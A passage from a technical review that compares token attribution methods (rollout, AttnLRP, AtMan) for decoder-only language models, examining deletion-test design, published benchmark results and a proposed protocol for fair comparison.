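Breaking the first part of the rule can make a good map look bad. Suppose that deleting the answer's previous word lowers a token's log-probability by 4, and deleting the most important prompt word lowers it by 2. A map of the whole context correctly ranks the previous word first, and a map of the prompt correctly ranks the prompt word first. If we delete each map's top token and compare the drops in log-probability, the whole-context map looks better only because it covers more tokens.

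Generating a new answer during the test causes a different error. Suppose the original answer has a log-probability of −2, which falls to −9 when we delete a key word. The model might then write another answer with a log-probability of −1. If we scored the new answer, we would conclude that the deletion helped, even though it made the original answer about 1,100 times less probable.

A faithfulness test can treat two attribution maps unequally even when they have the same target and eligible tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines Soft-NC, a measure in which the attribution scores set the probability of retaining parts of the input. Methods whose scores have different averages therefore retain different amounts of the input, so their results are not comparable. The paper rescales each method's scores so that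 all methods retain the same expected proportion.

### What should carry over to rollout, AttnLRP and AtMan

Nguyen did not run these experiments with rollout, AttnLRP or AtMan. Their definitions settle some of what would happen.

For a single generated token, making the prefix ineligible would not change how any of the three methods normally ranks the prompt tokens. Rollout multiplies the same matrices and AttnLRP runs the same backward pass, regardless of which tokens' scores we then read. AtMan suppresses one token at a time, so a prompt token's score does not depend on whether we also score the prefix. The correlation would therefore be exactly 1 for these methods, compared with 0.63 for Integrated Gradients.

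That is not always a virtue. Applied to the earlier target score, $3ag + 2b$, AttnLRP's rule for products and the removal of single tokens give:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's product rule | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Removing one token at a time | 3 | 2 | 3 |

AttnLRP ranks $b$ above $a$ whether or not we drop the column for $g$. But with $g$ fixed, removing $a$ lowers the target score more than removing $b$ does, so the ranking fails a deletion test that removes only prompt tokens. We could treat $g$ as a constant and give $a$ the full 3, but there is no clean way to do this in a real network, because after the first attention layer the vectors already mix information from the prompt and the prefix.

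AtMan is similar to the second row, but it weakens tokens instead of removing them. Its scores don't have to add up to the target score, as completeness would require. In this example, the effects of the three removals add up to 8, while the target score is 5.

The version of AtMan that suppresses similar tokens together can suppress parts of the answer so far, which should stay fixed when only prompt tokens are eligible. If "Jupiter" appears in both the question and the answer so far, suppressing the first can also suppress the second, because Deiseroth and colleagues compare each token with all the input tokens. Restricting the similar tokens to the prompt would solve the problem, but it could also change the ranking by an unknown amount.

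The effect of changing the target score depends on the method. Rollout has no target score, so its map stays the same, and a correlation of 1 between its rankings would not be evidence of robustness.

AttnLRP's ranking can change when the target is the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. AttnLRP is linear in the target, so the map for the difference is one logit's map minus the other's. Suppose two prompt tokens score 4 and 3 for "are", and 3.5 and 0.5 for "is". Their scores for "are" minus "is" are 0.5 and 2.5, which reverses their order under "are" alone.

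With AtMan, switching between a token's probability and its log-probability cannot change the ranking, because a suppression that lowers one more also lowers the other more. With Integrated Gradients, the ranking can change. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so points on the path where the token is still improbable count for more. Switching from log-probabilities to logits could reorder AtMan's scores, because suppression also changes the logits of competing tokens.

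No one has measured how much these choices would change the rankings of AttnLRP and AtMan on real questions. Measuring this for AtMan would take little extra computation, because an analyst could calculate several target scores from the same suppressed passes.

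## Which method does best in published comparisons, and were they compared on equal terms?

AttnLRP has the best published results of the three methods. AtMan is good at finding an answer in a passage but does badly on deletion tests, and rollout usually comes last. However, most of this evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods, and the tests differ in what is being explained and how the explanations are scored.

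### AtMan's test on GPT-J

Deiseroth and colleagues gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, SQuAD passages with questions and applied each method to the answer. They then checked how well the map matched the labelled answer in the passage. If $x_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for labelled tokens and 0 for all others, their measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i/\max_k x_k)\,y_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

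Precision is the share of the total score that falls on the labelled answer. Averaged over the dataset, it gives what they call mean average precision:

| Method | Mean average precision | Mean of the middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 81.8 |
| Chefer's gradient method | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Input × gradient | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Adapted rollout | 23.1 | – |

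AtMan leads Chefer's method by only one point on the ordinary mean, and Chefer's method has slightly better recall. But recall is not very informative here, because a map that gives every token the same score gets 100. That map would have a precision of about 2, since the answers average 3.4 tokens and the contexts 153. Rollout's 23.1 is far better, and if Deiseroth and colleagues did read the wrong rows, it might have been higher with the right ones.

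The precision formula also assumes that no score is negative. If the answer scores 5 and the other tokens add up to −3, precision is 250%. Deiseroth and colleagues give no rule for this case, although AtMan and input × gradient both produce negative scores.

### All three methods in the AttnLRP paper

Achtibat and colleagues tested the three methods on language models in four settings:

- On IMDB, LLaMA 2 7B classified film reviews through an added output layer, so the target was a class and not generated text.
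- On Wikipedia, the same model predicted the next word after the opening 512 tokens of an article.
- On SQuAD v2, Mixtral 8x7B answered questions in full sentences, and the target was the answer tokens within the sentence.
- Flan-T5-XL answered the same kind of question directly, and the target was the first answer token.

They used the two-order deletion test on IMDB and Wikipedia, with 4,000 texts from each. For SQuAD, they report how often the highest-scored token lay inside the labelled answer (top-1 accuracy) and how much the positive scores overlapped with it. Overlap is intersection over union, which is 1 for a perfect match. Higher is better in every column:

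| Method | IMDB, deletion | Wikipedia, deletion | Mixtral, top-1 | Mixtral, overlap | Flan-T5, top-1 | Flan-T5, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

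The deletion scores are in logits. In Achtibat and colleagues' Wikipedia test, deleting AttnLRP's lowest-scored tokens first left the target's logit 10.93 higher on average than deleting the highest-scored tokens first. The reported errors on that dataset are about 0.15 or less, so chance cannot explain AttnLRP's lead over AtMan.

Rollout did worse than random on both deletion tests, probably in large part because its scores shift towards the start of the text in a deep decoder. The next word usually depends heavily on the last few words, which rollout then ranks low. Deleting its lowest-scored tokens first would therefore remove the words that most affect the prediction.

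AtMan's results depend on the task. It found most of the SQuAD answers but did slightly worse than random on IMDB. Achtibat and colleagues observe that it performs poorly on what they call unstructured tasks, meaning classification and next-word prediction. Suppressing a SQuAD answer has a large effect because the answer often appears in only one place, whereas a hostile film review may contain many unfavourable words, so suppressing any one of them changes little.

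### Why AtMan wins on overlap

On Mixtral, AttnLRP had better top-1 accuracy but AtMan had better overlap. These results are compatible. Suppose one method always puts 72% of its score on the right token and spreads the rest over other tokens. Its top-1 accuracy is 100%, but it loses credit for the remaining 28% of its score. A second method puts its whole score on a single token and picks the right one 86 times out of 100. Its top-1 accuracy is lower, at 86%, but it puts more of its total score on the right tokens, 86% compared with 72%.

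AtMan's maps resemble the second kind. Achtibat and colleagues describe them as highly sparse, excellent in some examples and wrong in others. In the example where AttnLRP gave "18" the highest score, AtMan gave similarly high scores to "18" and "much", a word in the question.

This may also explain why the two papers report such different results for Chefer's method. It nearly matched AtMan on GPT-J. On Mixtral, gradient-weighted rollout beat AtMan on top-1 accuracy but had less than half of AtMan's overlap. Achtibat and colleagues used a later version of the method, which multiplies attention by gradients without the extra relevance step. But the precision measure in the AtMan paper, like overlap, rewards concentrated maps. If that paper had included AttnLRP, AtMan might well have come out ahead on Mixtral-like models.

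High overlap is useful for highlighting the answer in a document, but it is a weaker sign of faithfulness, because a faithful map may also include words from the question.

### Where the conditions differed

| Condition | AtMan paper | AttnLRP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J | LLaMA 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 |
| Answers of several tokens | Mean of the scores | Sum of the maps on Mixtral, first token only on Flan-T5 |
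| AtMan's target score | Log-probability | Log-probability |
| Tuning of AtMan | On images | On part of each dataset |
| Tuning of rollout | None reported | Tried, with little effect |
| Who ran the test | AtMan's developers | AttnLRP's developers |

Adding the maps for several answer tokens gives the same results here as averaging them, because neither paper's SQuAD measures depend on a map's scale. Normalising the rows first could have changed the ranking, but neither paper describes doing so.

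The first-token rule for Flan-T5 matters more, because if the answer is "Ibn Sina", the map explains only how the model began the name. The Mixtral evaluation also includes maps for later answer tokens, but Achtibat and colleagues do not say whether the answer tokens already written could receive scores. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, whereas Deiseroth and colleagues do not describe such a filter for SQuAD.

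AttnLRP's backward pass started from the logit's value, while the gradient methods started from 1. This difference is fair because relevance is a share of the logit, whereas a gradient measures how fast the logit changes and so naturally starts from 1. For one token, the starting value only rescales the map.

Using log-probabilities for AtMan put it at a disadvantage, because the deletion test measured the target's logit, and the two can move in opposite directions. Achtibat and colleagues write that AtMan relies on the softmax, but the method only requires a number to compare between passes, so the comparison could have used the change in the logit instead.

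Low numerical precision may also have hurt AtMan's results. Achtibat and colleagues ran all their computations in bfloat16, which spaces numbers between 16 and 32 at intervals of 0.125. Suppressing one token in a context of 512 often changes the logit by less than that, so many of AtMan's scores could be rounding error. AttnLRP should be less affected because it does not subtract the results of two nearly identical passes.

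They also suppressed only one token at a time in text. They used the version that suppresses similar tokens as well, but only for images. That version might have helped with repeated words in film reviews, but no published result shows that it does.

Tuning probably favoured AtMan and rollout over AttnLRP in Achtibat and colleagues' comparison. AttnLRP needed no tuning on language models. For AtMan, they used a subset of the data to choose suppression factors of 0.7 for Mixtral and 0.9 for Flan-T5, and for rollout they tried discarding outliers. Deiseroth and colleagues tuned none of the methods on text.

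These problems could explain part of AtMan's deficit on Wikipedia, but a gap of more than seven logits is large. Testing AtMan with logits and 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the gap remains.

### Do deletion tests favour perturbation methods?

A deletion test gives a perturbation method such as AtMan an advantage only if the method and the test make the same change to the model. For example, if a method scores each token by replacing its embedding with zeros, and the test does the same, the highest-scored token is guaranteed to cause the largest initial drop. AtMan did not have this advantage, because it scaled down attention scores, while Achtibat and colleagues' test replaced whole embeddings with zeros.

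Even a perfect match guarantees only the first step, because the test goes on to delete tokens in combination. Suppose tokens $a$ and $b$ state the same fact, which adds 4 to the target score if either is present, and token $c$ adds 1. The invented scores below come from removing tokens one at a time and from a method that divides the credit:

| Map | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Target score, highest deleted first | Target score, lowest deleted first |
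|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One removal at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 5, 5, 1, 0 |
| Credit divided | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 4, 0 |

The sequence 5, 4, 4, 0 averages 3.25, and 5, 5, 1, 0 averages 2.75. The lowest-first average minus the highest-first average is −0.5 for single removals and 0.5 for divided credit. A perturbation method can therefore do worse than random on a deletion test, as AtMan did on IMDB, even if its measurements contain no errors.

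This may also be why leave-one-out scored worse than AttnLRP on long film reviews in the BERT experiment by You and colleagues. Deletion tests therefore do not automatically favour perturbation methods, and when a text repeats information, they can favour methods that divide credit among the repetitions.

The two-order test favours methods with negative scores. When the test deletes AttnLRP's lowest-scored tokens first, it starts with those that counted against the target, which may raise the target's logit. Rollout has no negative scores, so it cannot identify these tokens. Publishing the curves for the two deletion orders separately would show how much of a method's lead comes from finding evidence against the target.

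### A later test of all three

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) compares the three methods on question answering while introducing a method of its own, MACS. Because its researchers were promoting neither AttnLRP nor AtMan, this is the closest thing to an outside comparison of the two:

| Method | Match with labels (higher is better) | Deletion, perplexity (lower is better) | Deletion, ROUGE-L (higher is better) |
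|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | 0.003 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | −0.039 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | −0.021 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | −0.126 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | −0.118 | 0.315 |

The label measure is the area under a precision–recall curve, which depends on how highly the map ranks the labelled tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, and ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Both deletion columns compare the two deletion orders.

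AttnLRP is far ahead of AtMan on all three measures. AtMan explains a change in mean loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so its poor perplexity result means it did badly even on a target score close to its own. The use of logits in the AttnLRP paper is therefore unlikely to fully explain why AtMan did worse there.

AtMan matched the labels about twice as well as rollout, but its average was slightly worse on both deletion measures, although the confidence intervals overlap. AttnLRP and MACS are also too close on the deletion measures to rank.

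ROUGE-L compares texts, so the model presumably wrote a new answer after each deletion in this test. Nguyen's rule of re-scoring the original answer would exclude such a test. The methods rank in much the same order on perplexity, so the choice of measure does not seem to have decided the result.

### Do labelled answers measure faithfulness?

A method can score well against labels without using any information about how the model reached its answer. SQuAD answers are phrases copied from the passage, and Achtibat and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. A program that searched the passage for the model's answer and highlighted it would therefore get nearly perfect top-1 accuracy and overlap, failing mainly when the phrase appeared more than once or the model worded it differently.

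A high score on SQuAD doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A very low score is more informative, because a model that answers from a passage has to get the information from somewhere in it. Rollout's top-1 accuracy on Mixtral is 0.05, barely above random. Even if some of the answers came from the model's memory, this is good evidence that the token rollout scores highest is useless for finding where in the passage an answer came from.

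In a February 2025 study, Arras and colleagues chose a task whose label is more closely linked to the prediction. A model reads the beginning of a sentence and must choose between two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are". The label is the verb's subject, and the target score is the logit of the predicted form minus that of the other. A text search cannot find the subject, because the verb doesn't repeat it.

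Of the three methods compared here, the study includes only AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues leave out rollout because it did worse than decomposition methods in earlier work and is not directly tied to a particular prediction. They leave out perturbation methods in general because these take a lot of computation and have extra settings. They mainly compare AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit into contributions from each layer and traces the attention part back to the tokens.

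The table shows how often the labelled subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. The study calls CP-LRP simply "LRP":

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| CP-LRP | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Random | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP came first on both Llama models and last of the three methods on both GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues do not know why, but gated feed-forward blocks may be part of the reason. Llama has these blocks and GPT-2 does not, and AttnLRP's rules for them improved its results in the earlier ablation. Two of the study's researchers also worked on AttnLRP, so their report of its poor results on GPT-2 is credible.

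The study also shows how much label errors can affect scores. An earlier benchmark had labelled the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked labelled token.

Even correct grammatical labels are incomplete. In "These keys to the old cabinet are", the word "These" also shows that the subject is plural. A model could use that word, and a faithful map would then give it some of the score, which would count against the method on the benchmark.

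### HETA and other recent comparisons

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with nine others, including rollout but not AttnLRP or AtMan. The target is always a single next token, which on the paper's own dataset is the first token of the answer. HETA multiplies a version of rollout that accounts for value vectors by a score that combines the curvature of the target's log-probability with the change in the predicted distribution when a token is masked.

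Their dataset has 2,000 texts, each made of an irrelevant story passage followed by a science passage that contains the answer. They add up the attribution on important tokens in the science passage and subtract the attribution on important tokens in the story, after scaling the total to 1:

$$\mathrm{DSA} = \sum_{\text{science}} \text{score} - \sum_{\text{story}} \text{score}$$

Rollout scored between −0.39 and −0.52 on four models. A score of −0.44, for example, could mean that it put 72% of its attribution on the story and 28% on the science passage. The story comes first, so this fits rollout's tendency to favour the start of the text.

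HETA's published DSA values are between 4.25 and 5.10, but its attribution scores are never negative, so if they add up to 1, the formula cannot give a DSA above 1. The published values must use some other scale or calculation, so we cannot tell from them how far HETA was ahead of rollout.

Their faithfulness results also raise doubts. They rely on Soft-NC, which retains different amounts of text for different methods, as discussed earlier. On Llama 3.1 70B, rollout's Soft-NC score was −1.48 on all three benchmark datasets, which would be a strange coincidence because the datasets cover word associations, stories and biographies. This comparison is therefore weak evidence against rollout, though stronger results elsewhere also count against it.

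*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also includes rollout in token-masking tests on Llama 3.1 8B, but doesn't list AttnLRP or AtMan among the competing methods.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study why language models make mistakes. It masks the highest-scored tokens until the model no longer ranks the erroneous token first. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP, so the paper concludes that either method would work. It adds that the gap was also small in the original AttnLRP paper, which is true for Flan-T5 and image models but not for Mixtral, as the earlier ablation showed.

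The developers of AtMan and AttnLRP ran their main comparisons on models released between 2021 and 2023, with short answers or single next words. Many current models write long reasoning before they answer. Pan and colleagues reported that AttnLRP found fewer of the key prompt tokens when Qwen 3 wrote such reasoning, so its lead on short answers may not carry over to long ones.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

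Someone without a stake in any of the methods could compare them as follows:

1. Choose at least two recent open decoder-only models from different families. Generate answers to 500 prompts with greedy decoding, divided among passage questions, ordinary text continuation and problems that require written reasoning. Save the answers and use teacher forcing from then on, in 32-bit arithmetic if memory allows.

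2. Explain one answer token and the whole answer separately. For each token, use the chosen token's logit minus the logit of the original runner-up, and add these differences for the whole answer. AttnLRP can start from this number, and AtMan can record how it changes. An increase in every logit cancels out.

3. Make only the words of the prompt eligible, leaving out chat markers and the start token. Keep the generated prefix fixed. If AtMan suppresses similar tokens together, restrict them to the prompt as well.

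4. Read rollout at the position that predicted each token. For whole answers, publish results with and without rescaling the rows, since the method does not determine their weights.

5. Set aside another 100 prompts for tuning and allow each method the same number of settings. For AtMan these should include the additive formula, for rollout the estimated attention shares from Herasimchyk and colleagues, and for AttnLRP the option of bypassing the softmax. Fix the settings before running the main test.

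6. Delete 5% of the eligible tokens at a time, in both orders, and measure the same target score on the original answer. Repeat this with two kinds of replacement, such as zero embeddings and a neutral token. Deleting whole sentences, as Walker and Ewetz do, would be a useful additional check.

7. Include leave-one-out scores, random scores and two rankings by position, one from the start of the prompt and one from the end. On passage questions, add a text search for the answer. If a method produces an invalid score on a prompt, drop that prompt for every method and report how often this happened.

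Achtibat and colleagues removed Wikipedia texts on which AtMan or gradient-weighted rollout produced invalid numbers, so the last step needs a rule for such cases. The rankings by position are just as important, because if rollout does no better than a list of tokens from first to last, its attention weights add nothing beyond token order.

The test is practical to run. Each prompt needs 80 forward passes for each method and target (20 deletions in each of two orders, with each of two replacements), so 500 prompts need 40,000. Computing AtMan's maps takes far more passes than testing them, about 250,000 if each prompt has 500 eligible tokens.

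The protocol can use the same target score for AttnLRP and AtMan, but AttnLRP divides that score among the tokens, while AtMan measures how it changes when a token is suppressed. The deletion test measures how well each method's ranking predicts the effect of removing words, so a method can do worse on the test and still be a valid measure of what it was designed to capture.

Rollout has no way to use the target score. Suppose we explain why a model preferred "are" to "is", then swap the two words and explain the opposite difference. The AttnLRP and AtMan maps both change sign, so their rankings reverse and their deletion scores stay the same. Rollout's ranking does not change, so its deletion score changes sign. Its average score over both directions is therefore always zero, however good its map of the context is.

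We could instead ask which tokens affect the whole next-token distribution, whatever word the model chose. That question suits rollout better, and AtMan could answer it by measuring how much the distribution changes when it suppresses each token. But this change is zero for the unmodified prompt, so AttnLRP would have no relevance to distribute among the tokens.
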